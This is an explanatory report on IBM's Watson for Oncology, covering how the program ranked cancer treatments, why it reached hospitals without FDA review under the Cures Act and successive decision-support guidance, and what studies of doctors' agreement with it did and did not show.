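# Why IBM's Watson for Oncology was sold without FDA review

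## What Watson for Oncology did and how it reached hospitals

Watson for Oncology was a computer program that ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals from the end of 2014. It took its name from Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

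In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical products, including some software, before they go on sale. There is no record that it cleared or approved Watson for Oncology. IBM presented the program as support for doctors, who would make the decisions themselves, and hospitals bought it on that basis.

### From patient record to ranked list

The most detailed account comes from STAT, a health news outlet whose reporters interviewed dozens of doctors and sat in on a training session. Scientific American reprinted it as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The reprint is dated September 2016, which is a year too early. STAT's report came out in September 2017, according to the Respectful Insolence blog post *IBM Watson not living up to hype* (2017).

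The program first needed the patient's details. If a hospital had linked it to its electronic medical records, the program extracted text from the patient's record and a clinician checked the result. Linking was expensive, and staff at hospitals without it had more to type. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering the details. If they were incomplete, the program prompted the physician for more, according to OncLive's *IBM's Watson Gains Commercial Acceptance in US* (2017). The nurse at Jupiter then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson".

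The program returned a list of treatments, with its top recommendation in green, the alternatives in orange, and the treatments it advised against in red. It also displayed journal articles and figures such as survival rates. On the morning STAT visited Jupiter, one case was a 73-year-old with lung cancer, for whom the program recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them, Sujal Shah, said the articles gave him more confidence in the choice, though he had learned nothing new. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

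The ranking came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the program which facts about a patient mattered and what to recommend in each situation. The program did not derive the ranking from the articles, though a user might well assume it had. A separate literature search, partly over articles that the hospital had selected, supplied background for a recommendation that the training had already determined.

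In the session that STAT's reporters watched, three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers worked through bladder cancer scenarios. One question was what the program should advise when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and there was also little evidence for the other option, more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, called this "the hard part of this whole game", because they had to assign the colours even though no one could be sure that an option deserved green without a trial behind it. Andrew Seidman, who led the session, acknowledged that the program would reflect the hospital's preferences. He called this "a very unapologetic bias" and thought that the experience of doctors who had seen thousands of patients was the next best thing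 to randomised trials.

Later sessions were to reinforce these choices with the hospital's own past cases. The cases taught the program which treatments its trainers preferred, without regard to how long the patients lived. Accounts of the cases differ. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson gave erroneous and unsafe cancer treatment advice for patients*, a summary of later STAT reporting, describes internal IBM slides that attributed unsafe recommendations largely to training on a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning hypothetical patients. Training was slow, and after nearly six years the program covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, admitted that keeping it current was a struggle. Treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer, for example, had recently changed within a week, and the program could not reflect the change until someone added new literature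 and cases.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that the program sometimes supported a recommendation with a study of a different group of patients. For some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, it recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that he would normally use only when the cancer had spread there. The study it displayed as support had shown that taxanes work in patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. Kang could not find out from the program why it had chosen the drug.

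Other users misunderstood what they were consulting. A medical director at Jupiter told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group with a version of the program, believed it drew on how doctors around the world treat colon cancer and on what had worked best. IBM added to the confusion when Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its Watson Health division, told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias from Memorial Sloan Kettering. The company later said she had meant Watson in general.

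### Devices, review and discretion

US law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and it does not work mainly by chemical action, as a drug does. Software can be a device, and the FDA had regulated some medical software for decades before Watson. The agency judges intended use mainly from the maker's labels, advertising and public statements. A program that recommends a chemotherapy regimen for a particular patient fits the wording of that definition fairly easily.

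The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. About half of all devices go on sale without premarket review, the agency's examination of a product before sale, and most of these are in Class I, the lowest-risk class. For Class II devices, which pose moderate risk, the agency usually checks whether the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and, if so, clears it. Class III devices pose the highest risk and need approval, which requires studies of safety and effectiveness.

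The FDA can also choose not to enforce rules that legally apply to a product, which is called enforcement discretion. The product is still a device, but its maker can sell it without review for as long as the FDA keeps to that policy. The agency normally sets out such policies in guidance documents, which bind neither it nor companies.

### The FDA's policy when sales began

In September 2013 the FDA issued guidance on medical apps for phones and tablets. The guidance deliberately left out clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. On 19 November, the agency's device chief, Jeffrey Shuren, explained its thinking to the health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee's transcript is titled *Examining Federal Regulation of Mobile Medical Apps and Other Health Software* (2014).

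Shuren's answers on software that recommends treatment were not entirely consistent. When one congressman asked whether the FDA would regulate apps for diagnosing and prescribing, Shuren said yes for certain diagnostic apps and no for "just certain treatment recommendations". Another asked about a bill that would exempt software giving patient-specific diagnoses or treatment recommendations, and Shuren agreed that it would exempt products the FDA ought to oversee. His examples were programs that mark possible cancers on mammograms and programs that plan radiation doses. He was relaxed about decision support in general. With IBM's witness in the room, he brought up the company's WatsonPaths project himself and said of such work that "those are not the stuff that we are touching". WatsonPaths was a different product from Watson for Oncology, and his remark did not bind the FDA, but a company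 planning to sell software that recommends treatment could reasonably have found it encouraging.

A written policy of sorts followed in April 2014. Congress had ordered the FDA to propose a framework for health software together with the federal office for health information technology and the Federal Communications Commission. The three agencies' *FDASIA Health IT Report* (2014) put "most clinical decision support" into a middle category called health management. The FDA did "not intend to focus its oversight on" products in this category, even if they met the legal definition of a device. It would leave alone, for example, drug interaction alerts, tools that bring up treatment guidelines relevant to a patient, and software that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's record. It would continue to regulate products such as software that detects disease in images, analyses electrocardiograms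 or plans radiation treatment.

Watson for Oncology is on neither list. Radiation planning seems similar, since it also determines how to treat a particular cancer patient. But Shuren had told Congress that radiation planning worried him because the calculation used to take several experts weeks and the result can go straight to the machine that delivers the dose. An oncologist who reads a drug recommendation can at least compare it with what she would have prescribed. On balance, the 2014 policy suggests, without stating outright, that the FDA would leave a product like Watson alone. The framework was a proposal for public comment, bound no one, and came with a promise of more clarity later. "Basically there just wasn't much new there," said Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, in Health Data Management's *Fed HIT Report Provides Few Details on Clinical Decision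 Support Software*.

### Sales, mostly abroad

IBM put the program on the market at the end of that year. Its early users were in India, China, South Korea and Thailand, and by December 2016 the company counted more than 30 hospitals and health systems as users. On 13 December 2016 President Obama signed the 21st Century Cures Act. Its Section 3060 excluded five kinds of health software from the definition of a device, including decision-support software that meets four criteria. In March 2017 Jupiter became the first hospital in the United States to use Watson for Oncology as a regular part of care.

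The exemption came two years after IBM began selling the program, but a few months before the program came into regular use in the United States. During those two years, IBM could offer it to American hospitals only because the FDA chose not to regulate it, and few American patients were affected.

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but STAT counted only two American adopters. The much-publicised Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which collapsed after the hospital had spent $60 million, was a separate system. IBM never came close to dominating the market, and *Watson Health sold for parts, telehealth lobbying surges, and another Nightingale* (Ross, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) reported the sale of Watson Health's core data and analytics assets to a private equity firm.

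No public decision has come to light in which the FDA found that Watson for Oncology was a device, found that it was exempt, or refused to clear or approve it. The program is "unapproved" only in the sense that the record shows no clearance or approval. The term does not mean that the agency turned it down.

Most customers were overseas, so other countries' rules mattered at least as much as U.S. rules. The evidence on South Korea is thin. Yoon Sup Choi, a venture capitalist and researcher there, told STAT that neither South Korean nor U.S. regulators required IBM to run a clinical trial before selling the system. His remark does not show whether Korean law treated the program as a device.

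The European Union had no general exclusion for software. *What's The Deal With Watson?* (2017), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explained that European regulators decided case by case, based on what the software does, how people use it and what its maker claims for it. Software generally counted as a device if it helped a clinician diagnose or treat patients and did more than store or convey data. The firm thought that Watson's research uses might fall outside the definition and that its treatment uses could fall within it. Watson for Oncology was used in treatment, so by this reasoning it was closer to being a device in Europe than in America. However, this was a law firm's general view of Watson, not a European regulator's decision on Watson for Oncology.

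### IBM's case to customers and to Congress

Intended use depends heavily on what a company says, so IBM's descriptions of the program had legal weight as well as commercial value. Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor and deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, gave the clearest description in a December 2016 company blog post, *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, where he wrote that "Watson is a complement to an oncologist, not a replacement". When Jupiter adopted the program, he told OncLive that it was too early to know whether it would reduce errors or improve outcomes. Other IBM staff were less careful. One sales representative told STAT that the program could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. The program could not do this because it was trained to reproduce one hospital's choices.

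The modest description of Watson was the one that mattered for federal regulation. Two months after the Cures Act, the law firm Arnold & Porter concluded that Watson would probably escape regulation in many of its uses, partly because public statements presented it as a tool that physicians were not meant to rely on primarily.

IBM had been making that case to Congress since at least 2013. At the November hearing, Zachary Lemnios, its vice president for research strategy, argued that the FDA's framework dated from a time when devices were physical, made at a single site and seldom modified, and that uncertainty about decision support would hold back investment. He said clinicians would use such software as one resource among several and would "not solely rely upon" it. When a congressman asked whether the FDA would regulate Watson like a medical device, Lemnios said he could not comment on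 Watson specifically. He instead discussed the distinctions a law should make: whether the software goes to patients or to clinicians, whether it supports a decision or makes one, and who interprets the result.

The bill before the subcommittee, the SOFTWARE Act, made similar distinctions. It would have removed "clinical software", meaning programs that inform health care providers without acting directly on the body, from the FDA's jurisdiction. IBM, the insurer Aetna and the telephone company Verizon sent letters of support. Shuren thought legislation was premature, and he criticised this bill for releasing mammogram and radiation software from FDA jurisdiction. A Senate bill, the PROTECT Act, was meant to address some of the criticism and also had IBM's backing, according to The Gray Sheet's *Health IT Deregulation Bill Introduced In Senate, With Powerful Industry Backers*. Neither bill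 became law.

The idea became part of a much larger package, the 21st Century Cures initiative led by Fred Upton, the Republican chairman of the House committee. A January 2015 draft exempted a category called "health software" from FDA oversight. Janet Marchibroda, a health policy specialist and former IBM employee, told Bloomberg News that tools like Watson would belong in that category (*This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress*, 2015). IBM argued that Watson differed from a device such as a cardiac pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials to prove it was safe and effective.

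Comparing the software to a pacemaker made IBM's position look stronger than it was. A pacemaker is a Class III device, the category for which the FDA demands the most evidence. According to Arnold & Porter, decision support before the Cures Act ranged from software that was not a device, to software under enforcement discretion, to Class II devices. Congress's realistic alternative to exempting such software was therefore a review for similarity to an existing product, which seldom requires the sort of trial a pacemaker needs. That review would still have taken IBM time and money, and a program with no close predecessor might have had trouble qualifying for it.

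It is hard to say how much IBM shaped the final law. Fierce Healthcare (2017), summarising an October 2017 STAT report, said that IBM had pressed lawmakers to ensure that the FDA would not regulate Watson as a device. IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, but that sum covers all subjects, and IBM says that only a fraction went on health software. IBM also had many allies, and the FDA had already said that it did not want to oversee most decision support software. The Act gave IBM and its allies more lasting protection than FDA guidance, because the agency can revise its guidance but only Congress can change a statute.

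The Act still gave IBM less than it had sought. Software that recommends treatments is exempt only if the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation. In late 2017, with FDA guidance on decision support due early the next year, eight IBM employees were registered to lobby on the issue.

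## Does the Cures Act exempt it? The four criteria applied

Section 3060 of the Cures Act, available on GovInfo, added subsection 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law that gives the FDA its power over devices. The subsection removes five kinds of software from the definition of a device. Four are fairly routine: programs for hospital administration, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, and programs that store or display test results. The fifth, in paragraph 520(o)(1)(E), is decision support for clinicians, and only this one could cover Watson for Oncology.

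### What the statute requires

Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four criteria. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or more general, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
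3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

None of the four criteria concerns the quality of the advice. A program could meet them all and still recommend the wrong drug, and the law leaves the clinician to catch the error.

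The criteria apply to each function of a product separately. If a product combines an exempt function with one that is a device, the FDA cannot regulate the exempt function, but it can consider how that function affects the rest of the product.

Exempt software can be brought back under regulation in two ways. One is for the Health Secretary to find that use of the exempt function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish that finding and the evidence for it with a proposed order, then allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing a final order. In making the finding, the Secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far it is meant to support a clinician's judgment, whether the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice, and who will use it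 and where. A failure in a program that recommends chemotherapy could cause severe harm, but there is no record of any Secretary proposing such an order for Watson for Oncology.

The FDA also keeps its authority over software that meets the criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class, even if the software would otherwise be exempt. Partly for such reasons, the law firm Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* described many decision support functions as still vulnerable to regulation.

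Some of the Act's wording was also vague. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* pointed out that no one could tell how the FDA would separate software that supports a decision from software that directs one. The statute also doesn't define the "basis" of a recommendation or specify how much of it a clinician has to see. The FDA has given four different answers to these questions.

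### Two drafts and a final guidance

The FDA first answered this question on 8 December 2017, a year after the Act, when it released *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017) as a draft for public comment. The draft set a demanding test for independent review, requiring that a doctor be able to "reach the same recommendation on his or her own" using publicly available sources. Its examples of exempt software included a program that suggests chemotherapy from a patient's history and test results, in line with the drug's label, such as a platinum drug for someone with a BRCA mutation. A program that chose a class of blood pressure drug by an algorithm it kept from the user was still a device.

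The chemotherapy example gives some support to the case for exempting Watson, but the rule about sources gives less. The FDA had in mind practice guidelines and published literature, but Watson's rankings came from the preferences of doctors at one hospital.

Critics thought the draft too stringent, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software*. The FDA loosened it in a second draft, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), which no longer required that a doctor be able to reach the same recommendation alone. The maker instead had to describe the logic and the underlying data in plain language, even if the algorithm was complex or proprietary. Sources no longer had to be public either, and could be information that the developer had communicated to the user.

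The 2019 draft also proposed enforcement discretion for clinicians' software whose basis they could not review, provided it only informed decisions about non-serious conditions, such as mild seasonal allergies. The FDA based this on a scale from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The scale grades software by how much its information matters to a decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Cancer is a serious condition, so Watson for Oncology would have had to meet the independent-review criterion or be regulated as a device.

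The FDA did not issue final guidance until 28 September 2022, the same year that IBM's sale of Watson Health's core assets became public. So for most of the program's commercial life, IBM had only the statute and two non-binding drafts to go by.

The final version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), was stricter about what counts as a recommendation. Exempt software could offer a clinician a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a single specific answer. Software was a device if it produced a treatment plan for a particular patient, gave a risk score for a disease, or supported an urgent decision. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because a machine made it. It thought clinicians were more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than the first item on a list.

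In one of its cancer examples, software that listed the approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer could be exempt, but in a very similar example, software that used the diagnosis and biopsy results to name one approved drug was a device.

According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), the final guidance excluded several types of software that could have qualified under the 2019 draft and dropped the proposed policy of enforcement discretion for low-risk products. MedTech Dive quoted a critic who thought the new interpretations were far from the statute's language. The criticism has some merit, since the statute does not mention risk scores, single answers or urgency. But "supporting" a decision has to mean something less than making it, and the FDA had to define the difference.

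### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA changed its guidance on which clinical decision support software qualifies for the exemption. That revision left outdated references to urgent decisions in the text, which the FDA removed in a minor correction on 29 January. The corrected guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The main change is that the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the criteria in every other respect. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which a clinician then revises and finalises. Some risk scores qualify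 too, such as a prediction of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A prediction for the next 24 hours does not qualify, and neither does a treatment plan that draws on the software's own analysis of brain scans.

Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than exemption because the FDA can withdraw it. The maker must also decide when only one option is appropriate. *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device companies, recommends recording why the alternatives are unsuitable.

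The list of devices no longer includes the example of software that names one chemotherapy drug. The examples of exempt software instead include a program that tells a clinician that a patient is in the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The program must still allow independent review.

The remaining changes are smaller:

- Medical information no longer has to be the sort of thing that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. It can qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care.
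- Occasional measurements, such as vital signs taken at separate visits, generally do not amount to a "pattern".
- Urgency now counts against software under independent review alone, because a hurried clinician has no time to check the reasoning. The software is a device either way.
- A maker can describe its general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most important information first. The FDA still recommends describing the data behind the software and the results of any validation studies.

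Innolitics regards most of this as clarification and says the policy on single recommendations is "new and real, but it's also narrow". That seems right, at least for a product like Watson for Oncology. The program gave a list rather than a single recommendation, so the new leniency matters less for it, and the FDA's examples of adequate and inadequate disclosure are nearly the same in 2026 as in 2022.

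### Watson's inputs and its ranked list

This section applies the 2026 guidance to Watson for Oncology, a product of the 2010s. The analysis is not an FDA finding, and it relies on how STAT's reporters described the program in 2017.

The program worked from text in the patient's record or details that a nurse had typed in, so it met the criterion that software not analyse medical images or signals. The FDA treats a radiologist's written report as medical information, even though software that analyses the scan itself is a device.

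A cancer program can easily cross this line when it deals with genetics. Software can be exempt if a clinician enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer, and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test. But software that reads a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved treatments is a device, because the FDA regards sequence data as a pattern. IBM sold a separate Watson package for genomic information, according to Scientific American. That package could be a device if it read such files.

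Watson for Oncology also displayed and analysed medical information, namely the patient's details and the journal articles. It ranked treatments by the preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, which had not been independently verified. The FDA expects general medical information to be independently verified as accurate and to match the quality of peer-reviewed studies and guidelines. The program probably meets this criterion anyway, because the preferences were part of its method, and the FDA deals with a program's method mainly under independent review.

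The third criterion looks easier. The program gave its recommendations to clinicians, and the FDA expressly accepts a prioritised list of treatment options. A green label strongly favoured a treatment, but the orange alternatives still gave the doctor a choice. If the program had marked one treatment green and every other treatment red, the list would in effect have been a single recommendation. The 2026 policy of discretion might then have applied, but only if the program met the other criteria, including the one on independent review.

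Patients also sometimes saw the output. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, doctors gave them a packet that Watson prepared, with possible treatment plans and scientific articles. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device under the Act. But here a doctor used the program and passed the material on, which probably keeps it within the criterion.

### Could a doctor see the basis?

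Two examples in the 2026 guidance come close to settling the matter. In one, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by analysing the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. This software is exempt because of what the maker discloses. The clinician can see:

- which details of the patient the software used;
- how the maker selected the studies, with the full reports and a short account of each study's strength;
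- the basis of the ranking;
- which studies most closely match the patient, along with the warnings on the drugs' labels.

In the other example, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way. The maker states clearly who should use it and which patient information goes into it, and the clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies. The FDA classes this software as a device because the clinician cannot get the full reports, and the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show information such as label warnings. The agency distinguishes the two programs only by what is disclosed to the clinician, so they could give equally good advice.

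Like the software in the chemotherapy example, Watson for Oncology dealt with chemotherapy and displayed studies. That may not have been enough, because the FDA wants clinicians to see the studies that most closely match the patient. In Taewoo Kang's taxane cases, the program cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Kang doubted the drug because his patients' cancer had not spread there.

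Better matching would have solved only part of the problem. In the FDA's chemotherapy example, the ranking comes from the studies, so a clinician can examine the basis of the recommendation by reading them. Watson's ranking came from its training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so Kang could have read the whole taxane study without learning why the program chose a taxane. The hospital's doctors may have had a good reason for the choice, but Kang could not find it out from the program.

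There is still a respectable argument that the program was exempt. Expert judgment is an acceptable basis for a recommendation: the FDA lists an "expert panel" among the approaches a maker may describe, along with statistical modelling and the pooling of clinical studies. The developer can also tell the user the source of a recommendation. IBM emphasized in its press releases that Memorial Sloan Kettering was the program's only trainer, so a careful buyer could have known whose opinion it was buying. Oncologists are used to weighing the opinion of a well-known cancer centre, and they usually have time to do so when choosing a treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, said that his hospital followed clinical evidence where it existed.

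Kang's case gives this argument some support. He noticed that the study did not fit his patient, and he did not have to rely on the program's judgment. The statutory test is what the maker intends the software to enable, so software could meet it even if some recommendations lack a satisfactory explanation. Whether a maker can simply assert the right intention is a separate problem. The FDA's detailed recommendations are also not binding, and a maker can use another method if it lets the clinician review the basis for the software's advice.

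The argument against exemption is that IBM disclosed whose judgment the software followed but not the reasoning. The FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, and naming a hospital does not do that. The FDA's guidance also gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The maker tells clinicians that the software learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites. The FDA still classes it as a device, because the clinician cannot tell exactly which information it used, whether the cases resemble his or her own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

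Watson's users had similar difficulties. A doctor who knew only that Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the program would not have known that some of the training cases were hypothetical, or that the trainers sometimes had to assign a green label without a trial to support it. Doctors would also have found it hard to judge how well the advice would suit patients elsewhere. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, told STAT that the hospital's patients were generally affluent. Jeng-Fong Chiou, whose hospital in Taipei used the program, said that Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects, and that his oncologists would have to adjust the recommendations.

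The information IBM did provide does not seem to have reached everyone. A nurse at Jupiter told STAT, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that the program "pulls from 300 journals", as well as from textbooks and a national database, and that Memorial Sloan Kettering supplied the clinical information. She knew the hospital contributed but not that it determined the recommendations. A clinician who understood the program this way would naturally look in the articles for the reasons behind its recommendations, but they were not there.

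Watson for Oncology as STAT described it probably fails the independent review criterion, and would therefore be a device under today's guidance. This conclusion is uncertain because the FDA allows a maker to put the explanation in the labelling instead of on the screen, so a manual that explained the training and the ranking rules in enough detail could change it. But Kang could not have learned from a general description which facts about his patient had led to the taxane recommendation.

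IBM could probably have fixed most of these problems without changing the program's advice. It would have had to state beside each ranking that the ranking reflected the judgment of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, list the facts about the patient that determined it, say where no trial supported the green label, and cite studies of similar patients. With those additions, the program would have had a good claim to exemption, even if the taxane was the wrong drug.

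## Did clinician review work as a safeguard?

The independent review criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation can also judge whether it is good. That depends largely on how much the clinician knows about the disease, which varied widely among Watson's customers.

### Specialists in Florida, generalists in Mongolia

The assumption that doctors would notice bad advice held fairly well at Jupiter Medical Center. In the lung cancer case that STAT's reporters watched, the oncologists already had a regimen in mind, so they would probably have noticed a strange recommendation. But this also meant the program had little to add. A Jupiter physician later told IBM that the hospital had bought it for marketing, and said, according to Healthcare Dive, "We can't use it for most cases."

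UB Songdo Hospital, in the capital of Mongolia, had no oncology specialists. Its generalist doctors, who had little or no cancer training, followed the program's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time, according to the STAT article in Scientific American. The figure comes from Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand and whose company owned most of UB Songdo. Chen thought the arrangement was hugely beneficial. He may have been right, since a generalist who copies Memorial Sloan Kettering's choices could easily do better than one who has to guess.

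A doctor who accepts almost every recommendation provides little check on the program. Either the advice was nearly always suitable or the doctors could not tell when it wasn't, and Chen gave no patient outcomes that would help show which. American law did not apply in Mongolia, but the Cures Act requires the user only to be a health care professional, which includes generalists. The exemption depends on doctors being able to check the advice, but the program had the most to offer doctors who were least able to do so.

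Expertise may not have been enough for doctors to overrule the program either. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients met with five doctors in a "Watson center" where a television screen displayed the program's output. Uhn Lee, who ran the program there, liked its effect on the hospital's hierarchy. Junior doctors could point to the survival rates on the screen, and a senior doctor who kept pressing for a different treatment would be humiliated. Sometimes that would have helped the patient, but it also meant that a senior doctor with a good reason to reject the recommendation risked embarrassment.

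### What the agreement studies measured

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which the program's recommendation agreed with the doctors' own choice. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), covered 638 breast cancers at Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bangalore, India. The hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists that discusses cases and agrees on treatment, had made its recommendations between 2014 and 2016. The researchers ran the same cases through Watson in 2016 and counted a match if the board's choice was in the program's green or orange category. Where the two disagreed, the board reviewed the case again without seeing Watson's answer, because treatments or guidelines might have changed. After this second review, the board and Watson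 agreed in 93 percent of cases.

Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, found problems with that figure. At the first comparison, the board and Watson had agreed in 73 percent of cases. The board then reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so the rate could only rise. If it had reconsidered the others, it might have changed its mind about some of them too. The board's choice matched the program's green recommendation in 46 percent of cases at that first comparison. The remaining matches came from the orange list, and the paper does not say how long that list was. A long enough list would include almost any reasonable treatment. Two senior oncology fellows had also read the records and decided how to enter each patient's details, so some of the program's apparent skill may have been theirs.

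Andrew Norden of IBM had promoted an early version of these results in 2016. Agreement was only 45 percent in metastatic breast cancer, but "Watson wasn't wrong", he wrote on IBM's blog. He thought the doctors had often overridden sound recommendations because of a patient's individual circumstances. That is quite possible, but if only agreement counts as evidence, no result could have made the program look bad.

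Agreement rates elsewhere varied widely. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) listed earlier results ranging from 56 percent for cervical cancer in Thailand to 96.9 percent for lung cancer in China. Another Chinese report on the list found that the program agreed with a tumour board on 79 percent of patients with early breast cancer and 70 percent of those with metastatic disease. The lowest figure came from Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, where oncologists agreed with Watson in about 33 percent of cases and the hospital dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that includes its oncology department, complained that the program gave too much weight to American studies. The Danish comparison is unpublished, and STAT did not report how many cases it covered or what counted as a match, so it is hard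 to compare with the others.

Some disagreements had little to do with medicine. South Korean researchers reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. McNamara and colleagues worked with three breast cancer specialists at a New Jersey hospital. The one who had previously practised at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's green option most often, in 84 percent of cases against 75 percent for the others. With only three doctors, that difference could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if concordance partly measures how closely a hospital's habits resemble those of the hospital that trained the program.

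Few of these studies were independent. The Manipal breast cancer paper had eleven authors, of whom three worked for IBM, a fourth had retired from it, and most of the rest worked at Manipal, an IBM customer. Uhn Lee co-wrote *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), a study of 65 gastric cancer patients at his own hospital. In September 2017 STAT found that all but one study of the program either came from a paying customer or had IBM staff as co-authors. These ties don't make the numbers false, and Coiera found his less flattering figures in the Manipal paper itself.

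### Agreement in 100 patients

As a hypothetical example, suppose a tumour board and the program each choose a treatment for 100 patients and agree for 90 of them, and someone later learns which treatment was best for each patient.

The board and the program agreed on 90 of the 100 patients. They chose the best treatment for 60 of those patients and an inferior one for the other 30, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated guideline. Of the ten patients they disagreed about, the board was right about five and the program about the other five. Concordance is 90 percent, but the board and the program were each right about only 65 patients.

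The 90 patients get the same treatment with or without the program. If the board keeps its own plan for the other ten, the program changes nothing. If the board follows the program for all ten, five patients get a better treatment and five get a worse one, so the total is still 65. In either case, the hospital could report 90 percent concordance, and its patients as a group would be no better off.

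A low rate is just as hard to interpret. The Danish oncologists may have been right to reject most of the program's advice, or they may have missed some good suggestions.

### When doctors changed their plans

A more useful figure is how often doctors changed a treatment after seeing the program's advice. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, reports this for the tumour board at Manipal. The board decided on each case first, then looked at Watson's recommendation and its supporting evidence. It changed its decision in 136 cases, or 13.6 percent. In 55 percent of these, its reason was that Watson had supplied recent evidence for a newer treatment. So even a panel of specialists sometimes found the program persuasive. The abstract calls the 13.6 percent an "incremental advantage", which assumes that every change was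 an improvement, but it reports no outcomes for these patients.

In the New Jersey study, McNamara and colleagues showed a selection of the records of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer to the three breast specialists and to ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers. Each doctor chose a treatment, saw Watson's options and chose again. The specialists changed their choice in 6.4 percent of cases, and the other oncologists in about 39 percent. The share of the other oncologists' choices that Watson marked red fell from 24.5 to 4.7 percent.

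McNamara and colleagues treat this as an improvement in the non-specialists' decisions, and it may well have been one. But they judged those decisions by Watson's own ranking, so any move towards the program counted as a gain. The specialists still chose red treatments in 11.5 percent of cases after seeing the advice. The non-specialists thus ended up closer to Watson than the specialists did, and some of them may have followed it where a breast cancer expert would have refused.

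The specialists may also have made mistakes. In seven cases, at least two of them rejected Watson's advice. In two of those cases, the paper lists one specialist as choosing hormone therapy for a tumour without hormone receptors, which such therapy would not normally help. The doctor may have made a mistake, or the table may be wrong. The paper does not report what the non-specialists did in the seven cases, which would have been the most revealing result.

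The study also had no control group, so some doctors may have changed their answers because they had a second look. And the version of Watson they used showed treatment patterns and survival figures from Cota, a data company, alongside its ranking. IBM and Cota employees co-wrote the study.

Evidence on patient outcomes is even scarcer. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) looked back at gastric cancer patients in Qingdao, China, and examined prognosis as well as agreement. A retrospective study like this cannot establish that following Watson's advice helps. Doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is old or frail, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they get. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice could live longer for that reason alone.

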